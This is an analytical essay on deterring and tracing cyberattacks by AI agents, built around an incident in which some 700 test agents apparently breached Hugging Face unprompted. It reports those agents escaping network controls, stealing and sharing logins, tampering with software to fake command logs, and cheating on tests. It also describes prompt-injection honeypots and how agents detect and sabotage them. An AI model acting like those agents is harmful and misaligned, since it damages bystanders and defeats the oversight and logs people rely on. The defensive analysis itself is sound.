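A more modest form of bargaining would not require new rights. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer a misaligned AI money, or computing power for its favourite tasks, in return for doing something that people can verify. Experts disagree about what such deals would involve and whether they are worth considering. The AI would have to want what is offered and believe that people will honour the deal.

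METR found a few simple trades among the July agents, including one in which two agents each agreed to keep a process running for the other in case one of them crashed. These trades suggest that agents can understand a conditional offer and act on it. But the agents were exchanging help that both could use at once, and they were working towards similar goals.

A bargain between people and AI agents would require the agents to have goals that last longer than a single task, because a promise of property or future trade would matter little to an agent that expects to stop running within days. The July agents showed some concern for what came after them, since they passed their work to successors and helped others to their own detriment. But their clearest goal was a passing score, which only OpenAI could offer or withhold. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were or that a score was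 at stake, so it had no threat or offer to make.

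## Making attacks costly or fruitless for an AI agent

Denial loses less of its effect than punishment does when the attacker is an AI agent, because denial does not depend on what the attacker wants or fears. An expired password, for example, fails for anyone who tries it. During the July intrusion, one agent used a stolen login to read details of a single Hugging Face server, then tried to read the secrets stored across the wider system. The agent had nothing to fear from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI, the attempt failed because the login lacked the necessary permission.

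Whether denial deters attackers is less certain, because that depends on how much an attacker loses by failing, and an AI agent may lose almost nothing.

### What a failed attempt costs

A person who fails to break in loses time and may leave traces for the police. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and is worth $100,000. If each attempt takes a day of skilled work at $500, a success costs $500,000 on average, and the attack isn't worth trying. If an agent can make the same attempt for $5, a success costs $5,000. To make the attack unprofitable again, the defender would have to reduce the success rate to below one in 20,000.

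The actual price can be far lower against weak defences. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately vulnerable Amazon cloud account, where agents looked for ways to reach protected data or gain more control. Across agents running on six current models, model use cost an average of $1.33 per objective achieved.

In a delegated attack, these prices matter to the operator, who pays them. In an unintended attack, the agent pays nothing and continues until it succeeds, decides to stop or uses up its allowance of time and computing power. Making each attempt take more time or computing power can exhaust that allowance sooner, but it gives the agent no reason to save it.

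A blocked agent may also use its remaining allowance to try a different route. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service on 6 July, three early attempts to reach the internet through it failed. By 00:06 on 8 July, an agent was online again. The next day, OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's attempt to connect, so that agent found a new flaw in the package service and used it to reach the internet.

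### Three barriers and 700 attempts

Suppose an intruder has to get past a login, a network filter and a permission check, and passes each in 10% of attempts. If the barriers are independent, the chance of passing all three in one attempt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so the defences stop 99.9% of single attempts.

If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one breach in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 0.5% for five attempts and about 50% for 700, roughly the number of agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

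The estimate of 1,000 attempts assumes that every attempt starts at the first barrier. If agents share what they find, one that gets past the login can share the way in, and the others can start at the network filter. Each barrier then takes ten attempts on average, so the whole attack takes about 30.

| Attempts | Chance of a breach if each attempt starts from scratch | Chance of a breach if agents share their progress |
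|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 3% | 59% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.8% |
| 700 | 50% | Nearly 100% |

A patient human team also keeps its progress, but few teams can afford hundreds of attempts.

The calculation treats each attempt as independent, which is reasonable if success depends on which approach an agent happens to try. But the 10% might instead be the defender's estimate of the chance that a barrier has any flaw at all. If it has none, the 700th attempt fails just like the first. One sound barrier is therefore worth more than several flawed ones, however low the combined odds of getting past the flawed ones appear.

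The barriers may also be less independent than they appear. If one stolen password opens all three, a single attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 41%. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the package service. Its report now recommends several controls for each security goal, chosen so that a flaw in one doesn't defeat the others.

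Finally, the calculation assumes that the defender never reacts. Defenders can change the result by limiting the number of attempts, stopping agents from building on each other's progress, or repairing the damage quickly.

Rate limits have to be strict to make much difference. To keep the risk below 1%, the defender could allow ten attempts if each starts from scratch, but only five if agents share their progress. Limiting each account or internet address is not enough, because agents can use many of both. The defender could instead count every failed request for a particular database, wherever it comes from, but then an attacker could lock out legitimate users by failing on purpose. Rate limits also don't restrict an agent that practises on its own copy of the software.

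Only the operator can keep agents from talking to each other, but a defender can make what they share less useful by dividing a network into segments, so that a break-in at one does not spread. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculate in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that with ten equal segments, an attacker who starts in one can do a tenth of the damage, but an attacker with a foothold in all ten can do all of it. The segments therefore need separate logins. Nagaraj and Lee write that if one login works everywhere, the result is "close to no segmentation at all" against an attacker who can strike many targets.

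Quick repair undoes the agents' progress. Suppose the defender changes the stolen logins after every 30 attempts, which sends the agents back to the first barrier. They still have a 59% chance of a breach in each round, so a breach within 700 attempts is almost certain. Changing the logins after every five attempts lowers the chance over 700 attempts to about 70%. It can't fall below 50% unless the repair also makes a barrier harder to pass.

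In July, defenders had very little time to respond. An agent first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 05:04 working logins were on the agents' message board. Logins that expire after a few minutes would help because they stop working even if nobody notices the theft.

### Decoys and planted text

Deception can also make an attack fail, or at least waste the attacker's time. A honeypot is a fake system built to attract intruders. A decoy credential is a login that opens nothing of value and raises an alarm when used. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use such a login, so the defender can treat any use as suspicious without knowing what the intruder wants.

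The agent that posted 14 Hugging Face logins to the message board on 10 July had first checked that they worked. If one had been a decoy, Hugging Face would have had a warning the day before agents got into its servers. OpenAI is now adding similar tripwires to its own research systems.

Researchers began designing traps specifically for AI attackers in late 2024. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, described one in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) that was meant to detect AI attackers, not stop them. The researchers modified Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that imitates a server's command line, by adding prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a language model will read. These were meant to make the agent do something extra and then reveal its original instructions. The researchers also timed the replies, assuming that ordinary attack software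 couldn't answer a question written for a person and that a person couldn't answer as fast as a model.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system that lures an attacking agent to a decoy with an apparent weakness and plants instructions in the decoy's replies to send the agent off course. In a more aggressive mode, the instructions lead the agent to give the defender control of the machine it is running on. This is a form of hacking back, and the machine may belong to a bystander. The paper argues that such traps make automated attacks less predictable and more expensive, which could force attackers to put people back in charge of each step.

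*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) relies less on planted instructions. Most of its techniques exploit other weaknesses of language models, such as their biases and limited memory, for instance by trapping an agent in a loop. The researchers reported protecting all 11 machines in a set of hacking challenges. However, the agents they tested had no special knowledge of such traps, and later models are better at ignoring planted instructions.

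Two researchers who worked on the 2024 designs now also note, in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions. Their newer traps contain no such instructions. Instead, a fake service requests information before giving the agent what it wants, as a real service might.

### Tests on 2026 models

Tracebit, which sells decoys, has tested deception on recent models in two rounds. In the first, described by SecurityBrief UK, it hid a short text in a decoy secret to trigger the attacking model's safety guardrails, which can't work on a model without them. In the second, in October, it tested nine other techniques, separately and together, in 773 runs with seven models.

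Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a different design in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. Before any attack, a model reads a web application's code and plans decoys to suit it. When a visitor uses a fake login or touches a decoy, a router marks that visitor as an attacker and redirects all their later activity to an isolated copy of the application, which holds a fake secret. The researchers tried this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, the free testing tool that attackers adopted in the summer.

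| Defence | Attacker | What counted as success | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that sets off guardrails | Five models | Completing any attack path | 91% of runs | 15% of runs |
| Nine techniques together | Seven models | Reaching at least one objective | 70 of 71 runs | 13 of 70 runs |
| Decoys and an isolated copy | Claude Opus 4.8 | Compromising the real application | 26 of 40 tasks | 5 of 40 tasks |
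| Decoys and an isolated copy | ARTEX | Compromising the real application | 20 of 40 tasks | 0 of 40 tasks |
| Decoys and an isolated copy | ARTEX, on new tasks | Compromising the real application | 15 of 20 tasks | 0 of 20 tasks |

The effects are large, but most of these results measure single attempts. With all nine of Tracebit's techniques in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten runs, and Anthropic's Opus in three of ten. If Opus succeeds 30% of the time and its runs are independent, an operator who starts five runs has an 83% chance of at least one success. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers can run attempts in parallel and that more capable models are harder to deceive. It ran only about ten tests of each combination, all in one environment.

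Deception did slow the agents down. After five minutes, they had reached an objective in 41 of 71 ordinary runs, but in none of the 70 with all nine techniques. Astra spent 81 minutes on a run instead of nine, and the average cost of an objective across six models rose from $1.33 to $31.10. One technique, which made agents crack layers of encryption, delayed GLM 5.3's first success from four minutes to 31, though all ten runs still succeeded. Such a delay helps if an alarm has already gone off and someone is repairing the system. Otherwise, the attacker still gets in, but later and at a cost that is still low.

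The isolated copy puts the real application out of the agent's reach, so the defence doesn't depend on the agent preferring the decoy. In about half of the runs with the defence, ARTEX's attack succeeded, but only against the copy. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. Misleading the agent in this way may have an advantage over an ordinary barrier, since an agent that believes it has succeeded has less reason to look for another route.

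The defence may be less effective than the zeros in the table suggest. Nine of ARTEX's 40 original tasks produced no valid run with the defence. Across both task sets, 30 tasks had a valid defended run and had been solved by ARTEX without the defence. ARTEX solved none of these with the defence in place, but that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 11.6%. A real attacker could also return under a new identity, and the router would treat it as a new visitor. An attack gets through if it reaches the real application before the agent touches a decoy.

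Designs that leave the real weakness within reach have had mixed results. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, which places decoys beside the real weakness. It lowered the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare lures agents into a fake server, and no real break-ins were reported on 15 tasks, with up to three attempts at each.

### Agents that know about decoys

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), which summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, suggests that recognising a trap doesn't always stop an AI model from attacking it. The researchers showed 21 models 174 extracts from file listings, web traffic and similar records, and asked them to mark what they would attack. The models marked traps as targets 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. When a model's reasoning identified something as a trap, the model still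 marked it as a target 73% of the time.

In the same study, decoys made the human testers 22% less likely to go after real weaknesses but had no clear effect on the models, which often marked both the decoys and the real weaknesses. A decoy may therefore reveal an AI attacker without diverting it from real weaknesses, which is a reason for defenders not to rely on distraction.

However, marking a line in an extract has no downside for a model, unlike following a false lead, which uses up an agent's time. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered in a single step, without tools or memory. The blogger also notes a conflict with another Tracebit experiment, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success.

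Attackers can also teach their agents to recognise honeypots. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, gave one group of agents a guide to the signs of common honeypots, including Cowrie. These agents identified 97% of the honeypots, compared with 19% for agents without the guide, although both groups had nearly the same evidence. The guided agents mistook a real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. The researchers also showed that an attacker who recognises a honeypot can sabotage it. One malformed message froze a fake industrial controller, which still appeared to be online and kept no record of the attack.

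That result applies to standard honeypots with published flaws, and defenders can build decoys without those flaws. A suspicious agent may also believe a false warning. One of Tracebit's techniques was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. With four of the models, this report alone cut the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents stopped even though real weaknesses were still open to them.

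### Stopping an attack or sending it elsewhere

An attacker who leaves one organisation alone may attack another instead. The first organisation cannot tell this from deterrence, but the total number of attacks may not have changed.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, model this choice. An attacker can strike either an AI system that K firms share or a single firm. Striking the shared system causes harm M at every firm, costs C, and brings an expected penalty P. Striking the single firm causes harm v, costs c, and brings almost no penalty. If the attacker values each unit of harm at λ, the shared system is the better target when

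λMK − C − P > λv − c

Suppose 50 firms share the system, λ and M are both 1, C is 20, P is 15, v is 5 and c is 2. The attacker gains 15 by striking the shared system and 3 by striking the single firm, so it chooses the shared system. If better defences raise C to 40, the attacker would lose 5 by striking the shared system, so it strikes the single firm instead.

Total harm falls from 50 to 5, but the single firm is worse off and the attacker has not been deterred. The model doesn't let the attacker choose not to attack. If it did, the attacker would make that choice only once the single firm's defences had also raised c above 5.

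Nagaraj and Lee also consider defenders who remove dangerous access altogether, for example by withdrawing an agent's permission to make payments. In their model, removing half of the access halves the chance that an attack of a given intensity succeeds. It also halves the prize, so the attacker puts in half the effort, and the overall risk falls to a quarter. If an agent kept trying just as hard regardless of the prize, denying it access would still make its attacks less likely to succeed but would not deter it, so the risk would fall only by half.

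Nagaraj and Lee assume that an attacker has a fixed amount of effort to divide between methods the defender can detect and methods it can't. If the two are equally rewarding at first and better monitoring halves the return on detectable methods, the share of effort going into undetectable ones rises from 50% to 80%, under one plausible assumption about how quickly returns diminish. Harm from undetectable methods rises by about a quarter, although total harm falls by about a fifth. Nagaraj and Lee are most worried about undetectable attacks that nobody can reverse, and they conclude that the best detection budget against a sufficiently capable attacker is zero.

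That conclusion is too strong as practical advice. The paper describes its numbers as illustrative, and its model treats detection and prevention as separate purchases. The router that Roh and colleagues tested links the two, cutting off attackers' access to the real application as soon as a decoy exposes them. The model's assumption of fixed effort is more realistic, at least for an agent with a set allowance to use up, whereas a person can decide to do less as the work gets harder.

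The attacker in the model profits from doing harm, so the model fits an unintended attack less well. An agent that is only trying to finish its task will go wherever it thinks it can find what it needs. In July, the agents used outside accounts to store data and relay traffic, and if one of those accounts had been better protected, they could probably have easily used another. A particular private dataset is harder to replace, so locking it away might have ended the agents' search for it, or might have led them to guess where else to find a copy.

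## Tracing an attack to a system and to the people responsible

Hugging Face learned on 20 July 2026 whose AI agents had broken into its systems, a week after it had locked them out. It found out because OpenAI, which was investigating a different alert, contacted it. Attacks by AI agents lack several of the clues that investigators use to identify human attackers. The agents also leave new clues, but many of these are in records held by the company that supplies or runs the model, which the victim can't see.

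### From a suspicious file to a sponsor

Investigators usually start with a small piece of evidence and use it to find more. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes each event in an attack by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. An analyst who knows one of these can use it to look for the others, which is called pivoting.

Suppose a company that makes control units for power grids finds unfamiliar malware on a server. The malware is the capability. It contains the web address from which it receives commands, and that address is part of the infrastructure. Two electricity suppliers then find the same address in their own network records, so there are now three known victims. A known group may also turn out to have used the address in an earlier attack.

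Analysts also study attackers' habits, because people reuse scripts, favour certain tools, keep office hours and leave comments in their own language. These habits can connect an attack to a group even if every machine involved is new. To name a sponsor, analysts must also make inferences from who the victims are and who would benefit. Rid and Buchanan (2015), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, separate how an attack worked, what sort of operation it was, and who was responsible and why. They treat attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, so an investigator can be partly right or fairly sure.

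A clue reduces uncertainty only if it is more common in one suspect's attacks than in another's. Invented figures for two groups show how much AI agents could change this.

| Clue | Share of Group A's attacks | Share of Group B's attacks | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular way of writing scripts | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| Activity in one time zone's office hours | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
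| An electricity company as the victim | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |

If the groups are equally likely suspects at first and the clues are independent, finding all three makes the odds 120 to 1 (8 × 3 × 5) that Group A is responsible. If both groups use the same AI agent, which writes its own scripts and works day and night, the scripts and working hours no longer favour either group. Only the third clue still does, so the odds fall to 5 to 1, and an investigator who named Group A would be wrong about one time in six.

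Deliberate deception could do more damage to attribution. *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, an article by the security company Conscia, warns that an operator could tell an agent to copy another group's techniques and timing. If Group B's agent imitates Group A's scripts while attacking an electricity company, an analyst who still trusts the old 8 to 1 ratio would put the odds at 40 to 1 that Group A was responsible.

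### Clues that agents remove or blur

Victims can no longer infer much from an attacker's working hours, because agents work through nights and weekends. Language is also a much weaker clue, because a model can write fluent English comments in its code no matter who is directing it.

Attackers' habits become harder to recognize. Conscia expects unrelated groups that use the same agent to look alike, because the software picks whatever seems most effective on the system it is attacking. For the same reason, one group could look different at each victim. Attackers' tools have also become less distinctive. Anthropic reports that the attackers in the GTG-1002 spying campaign relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools, and that their own software mainly connected these tools to Claude.

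A skilled attack used to suggest that a government was behind it, but CyberScoop reports that Anthropic found AI has removed the advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. Chinese undergraduates ran one of the operations Anthropic disrupted, a workshop for attack code.

Infrastructure still leaves a trail, but it often leads to a bystander. The July agents worked from a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and stored data in a stranger's account on another service. They had found that account's login in a public archive of leaked text, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). An investigator who looked up the account's owner would have found someone uninvolved in the attack.

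Some of the agents' early requests came directly from an OpenAI server, and METR found that Hugging Face rejected some of these as bot traffic. This was weak evidence of an attack, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and had ordinary reasons to connect. Agents also looked for relays that would make their traffic look like it came from home internet connections.

The choice of victim is still a useful clue when a person wants the attack, because someone has to decide what is worth stealing. It was also a better clue in July than it might have seemed. In a later reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with AI hacking tests. That would have pointed to somebody with an interest in such tests, though this group includes most large AI developers, many academics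 and anyone hoping to cheat on them.

### Session logs and model fingerprints

AI agents keep a running record of their instructions and their reasons for each step, which human intruders rarely do. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how investigators recovered more than 1,000 sessions from agents that had run on a machine they were able to examine. The logs included the attacker's instructions, the tools and the models' reasoning. Together with other files, they documented break-ins at at least 14 companies. The wording of the instructions in such logs can reveal the operator's language and aim, and sometimes a mistake the operator made.

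While shutting the attack down, Hugging Face also recovered agent logs from the application at Modal. The agents had encrypted many of their commands and split them into pieces. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. By 16 July it could describe in some detail what the intruder had done, but it still did not know which model was responsible or whose it was.

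The agents' behaviour might have identified the model. Conscia suggests studying how an attacking system makes decisions, such as how many times it fails before changing its approach, or whether it targets logins before individual computers. Bollinger and colleagues propose looking for statistical habits, such as the domain names an agent tends to choose, quirks in its language and its default cloud provider. They rate this method moderately feasible and moderately useful. They give round-the-clock activity their lowest rating for usefulness because it is easy to mimic.

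Neither source measures how often these proposals would pick out the right model. They would have been hard for outsiders to apply to the July attack, because most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model and outsiders had no sample of its behaviour to compare. The remaining agents ran on a commercial model but used the same message board and copied the same tricks, which would have made the two models harder to tell apart.

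Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the model, and a popular model has millions of users. The software that an operator builds around the model may reveal more about the operator. Hugging Face thought it recognised a security research framework in the July attack, though it could not name the model. Anthropic's study of banned accounts found that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise their agents and no longer by technical skill. A group that builds an unusual framework and reuses it may be recognisable even if it changes models. Groups that all download ARTEX, the free attack tool, will be much harder to tell apart.

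### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, when it asked as a customer whether the attack had affected its data. (Willison dates this to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.) Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police, but OpenAI does not mention the police in its account of how the source was found.

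On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual requests to its identity systems, which control who can log in to what. The alert had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. Investigators traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that agents in an earlier run had copied a secret signing key to an outside website. This led them to the stranger's account that the agents had been using for storage. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face logins among the files there.

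OpenAI got in touch again, this time so that Hugging Face could cancel the logins. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise until then that its test was connected to the break-in. The two companies' evidence matched in three places:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins because its own investigation showed that the intruder had taken them.
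- The network name of OpenAI's internal package service had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- Both companies had found the same outside storage account.

The logins alone would have been suggestive but not conclusive, because two intruders can steal the same password. The storage account and the network name made coincidence very unlikely.

Hugging Face therefore held a piece of evidence with OpenAI's name on it. OpenAI does not say in its report when Hugging Face found it. The evidence would have been ambiguous by itself, because an intruder might have taken over an OpenAI server to hide behind, just as the hacker in Lin's example used 84-year-old Karen's computer. OpenAI's records were needed to show that the attack had started at OpenAI.

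The identification also involved some luck. The alert on 19 July came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research systems and had contributed nothing to the break-in at Hugging Face. If those agents had been less active, OpenAI might have continued to see itself as just a worried customer. The identification also depended on OpenAI's willingness to tell Hugging Face what it found, which a criminal who discovered the same files probably would not have done.

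### What a model provider can see

Anthropic identified the GTG-1002 campaign by noticing how the attackers were using Claude. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. While each target could see only what happened on its own network, Anthropic could see that the same operators had targeted roughly thirty organisations, and could read the instructions in which they posed as employees of security firms.

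A provider may also recover clues that the victim has lost. If it can separate the agents' work from the few minutes people spent approving the main steps, it could still work out when those people were awake and what language they typed in.

Anthropic has published a detailed account of how the attack worked, but not the evidence that led it from the accounts to a Chinese state-sponsored group. There are decent reasons to withhold that evidence, since a list of the attackers' mistakes would help them avoid repeating them. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic on the attribution, which is the most consequential step, and the company has a commercial interest in how people see its security work. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude was used. It saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, whose later work may have left no trace in Anthropic's records.

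Account records can also point to the wrong person. Attackers buy illegally resold access to commercial models, and some steal it, as did the French-speaking activist who broke into websites in the spring of 2026. The account is then in another victim's name. Attackers can also divide the work between several providers, each of which may see only a series of harmless-looking jobs. Conscia concludes that confident attribution will increasingly depend on the few organisations that can see activity across many victims, such as AI providers, cloud companies and governments.

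### Open-weight models on private machines

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no provider with records to search. On 16 July, Hugging Face raised the possibility that the attack had used such a model. If it had, and the operator had run the model privately, there might have been no second company to recognise the stolen logins.

Bollinger and colleagues compare four ways of running an agent, from a large cloud service to a machine the operator owns, and find that outsiders see less as the setup gets closer to private hardware. They consider traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models the most reliable place to detect a powerful agent. An agent whose model runs on the same machine doesn't produce that traffic.

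Some evidence remains. An attacker who wants hundreds of agents at once will probably have to rent computers, and the rental company will have payment and network records even if it never sees the agents' instructions. The agents' session logs may also be on the attacker's machine. In *Captured Logs*, investigators could read such logs because the agents had run locally, although those agents used commercial models. But the police would have to find the machine first, and a careful attacker would turn off logging.

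When an operator delegates an attack to an AI, investigators can still look for evidence of the operator's interests. Conscia points out that somebody has to define the objective, decide which information is valuable and accept a level of risk. Over several attacks, those choices may form a pattern that no model would produce by itself.

An unintended attack by a privately run model would be the hardest to trace. There would be no provider, no hostile aim to infer from the choice of victims, and possibly no person who knew about the attack. A small company might leave an agent working on a database problem overnight, find the problem solved in the morning and never learn whose login the agent had used. Even OpenAI, which had a security team and a monitoring tool, didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face until days after the attack began.

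### Who did what among 700 agents

Once the two companies had named the source, investigators still had to work out how roughly 700 agents had shared the work. Agents on the message board chose their own names, and METR was initially unsure whether each name referred to one agent. It became more confident after OpenAI supplied fuller records that let it match messages to the agents that wrote them. METR tested this matching on 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

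The records also gave only a start and end time for each agent, not times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events. Computer resets had wiped some activity. METR's search found faked commands in 96 agents' records but missed at least one other agent that had faked them. All the fakes METR saw were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to notice.

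METR could not check everything, even with $400,000 of computing credits. During six days on site, its AI assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. Few victims could afford such an investigation, and none could begin it without the operator's files.

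METR's reconstruction suggests that the agents had no clear leader. One agent was the first to ask for a Hugging Face login, another found it, and a third probably assigned the search. Another agent's instructions brought in hundreds of others, and yet another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and then began directing other agents. The main coordinator of the earlier cheating projects played only a minor part.

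It is hard to say which of these agents was most responsible, and the answer may not matter much. Arresting the head of a criminal group removes someone with rare contacts and experience, but these agents were mostly copies of one model, so other copies could take over their roles. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinators stopped early on 12 July, but by the next day another agent was coordinating a new attack on OpenAI's package service. METR studied 100 agents that joined at the peak, and only 25 appeared to have joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. Over 90% of the established agents took part, which suggests that the causes lay in the model, its training and the test, and OpenAI can learn more from this than from identifying the most responsible agent.

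The detailed work did show that no person had started the attack. METR could follow the records back to an agent asking for help with a task it could not solve. Without those records, Hugging Face would have had only OpenAI's word that nobody had ordered the break-in. Who should be held legally responsible is a separate question, which doesn't depend on identifying one agent among the 700.

### Agent identifiers and logs

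Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose measures in *Visibility into AI Agents* that would make such investigations easier. An agent would carry an identifier that a website could use to recognise it as an AI agent and find out who was running it. Operators would also monitor agents as they worked and log their actions. Chan and colleagues recognise that these measures could harm privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the records.

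Identifiers would help most with agents that are behaving more or less normally. If an agent overloads a website by mistake, the site's owner could look up the operator and complain. Identifiers would have helped Hugging Face much less. The July agents came in through somebody else's application and used real users' logins, so any label OpenAI attached to their requests would probably have been lost on the way. A website can block agents that lack an identifier, but only if it can detect that a visitor with a valid login is an agent.

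On OpenAI's own network, many agents shared one login for the package service, so no one could tell from the login alone which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the login from new work on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July, agents were leaving one another messages through a part of the service that, as Willison notes, did not require a login.

The July logs show that some agents edited the log files they could reach, but this achieved nothing because OpenAI kept the real records elsewhere. The faked commands did get into the real records, because agents had tampered with the software that carried out their commands. This suggests that a log should be out of the agent's reach and record what the computer actually ran, as well as what the agent appeared to ask for. It should also record the time of each action and survive a reset.

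The agents ran into the identity problem themselves. On 13 July, one of them admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages, and by the end of the day at least 19 had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. Signatures could prove that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which agent held it, because no trusted party had issued the keys. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking it. An identifier scheme for the whole internet would need an issuer that websites trust, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately would have no reason to apply for an identifier.

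## Mistaken blame between states

A government that finds foreign intruders in its networks may want to retaliate with sanctions, a counter-attack or military force. If it blames the wrong state, it punishes an innocent one and risks starting a conflict. AI agents can also attack without anyone intending it, so it is possible that no state ordered the attack. A government that takes this possibility seriously will retaliate wrongly less often, but will find it harder to punish a state that did order an attack and then blames its software.

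*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how the United States nearly retaliated against the wrong party in 1998. While the US was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, intruders were taking sensitive data from its military networks through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

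### How doubt about one suspect helps the others

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender sees only a noisy signal of who attacked, if anyone did. This signal stands for all the available evidence, such as the style of the malicious code and the location of the servers. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

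An attacker gains something from attacking but loses 1 if the defender retaliates. The defender gains y by retaliating but loses 1 if its target is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates only if it thinks the probability that the suspect is guilty is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure.

The main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more often too. After every incident, the defender suspects the aggressive attacker more and the others less, so the others face a lower risk of retaliation. MIT News quotes Wolitzky as saying that instinctively retaliating against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity".

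Better detection can make matters worse. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities, and Saudi Arabia at half.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who is behind attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli and stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia then attack whenever they can.

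Better monitoring for AI agents could have a similar effect. If a government detects more intrusions by stray agents but can't tell them from state attacks, each detection becomes weaker evidence against any state. The government would still want to detect these intrusions so it could repair its networks, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

### An attack that no state ordered

Suppose a government has two equally likely suspects for an attack, states A and B. Investigators find a piece of malware that would turn up in 80% of attacks by A and 20% of attacks by B. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of finding the malware gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B. The probability that A was responsible is therefore 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. If the government's threshold for retaliation is 75%, it would retaliate against A.

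Now suppose the government also gives an unintended attack a 20% chance, which leaves 40% for each state. Suppose too that the malware would turn up in half of unintended attacks. The results are 0.32 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.10 for an unintended attack. A's share is now 0.32 ÷ 0.50, or 64%, so the government waits.

| | State A | State B | Unintended attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two suspects, before the evidence | 50% | 50% | Not considered |
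| Two suspects, after the evidence | 80% | 20% | Not considered |
| Three possibilities, before the evidence | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Three possibilities, after the evidence | 64% | 16% | 20% |

The malware still favours A over B by four to one, but it isn't evidence of whether anyone ordered the attack. With these numbers, an initial probability of just over 6% that the attack was unintended would be enough to make the government wait.

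The government would need evidence that someone meant the attack to happen before it could act. If investigators recovered instructions naming the target, and such instructions were four times as likely to turn up after an ordered attack as after an unintended one, A's share would rise to just over 75%.

In 100 incidents with the original evidence, A would have ordered 64 of the attacks. If the government retaliated against A every time, it would be wrong in the other 36. A government that had never considered an unintended attack would expect to be wrong only 20 times. Waiting would avoid all 36 mistakes but would let A go unpunished for the 64 attacks it ordered.

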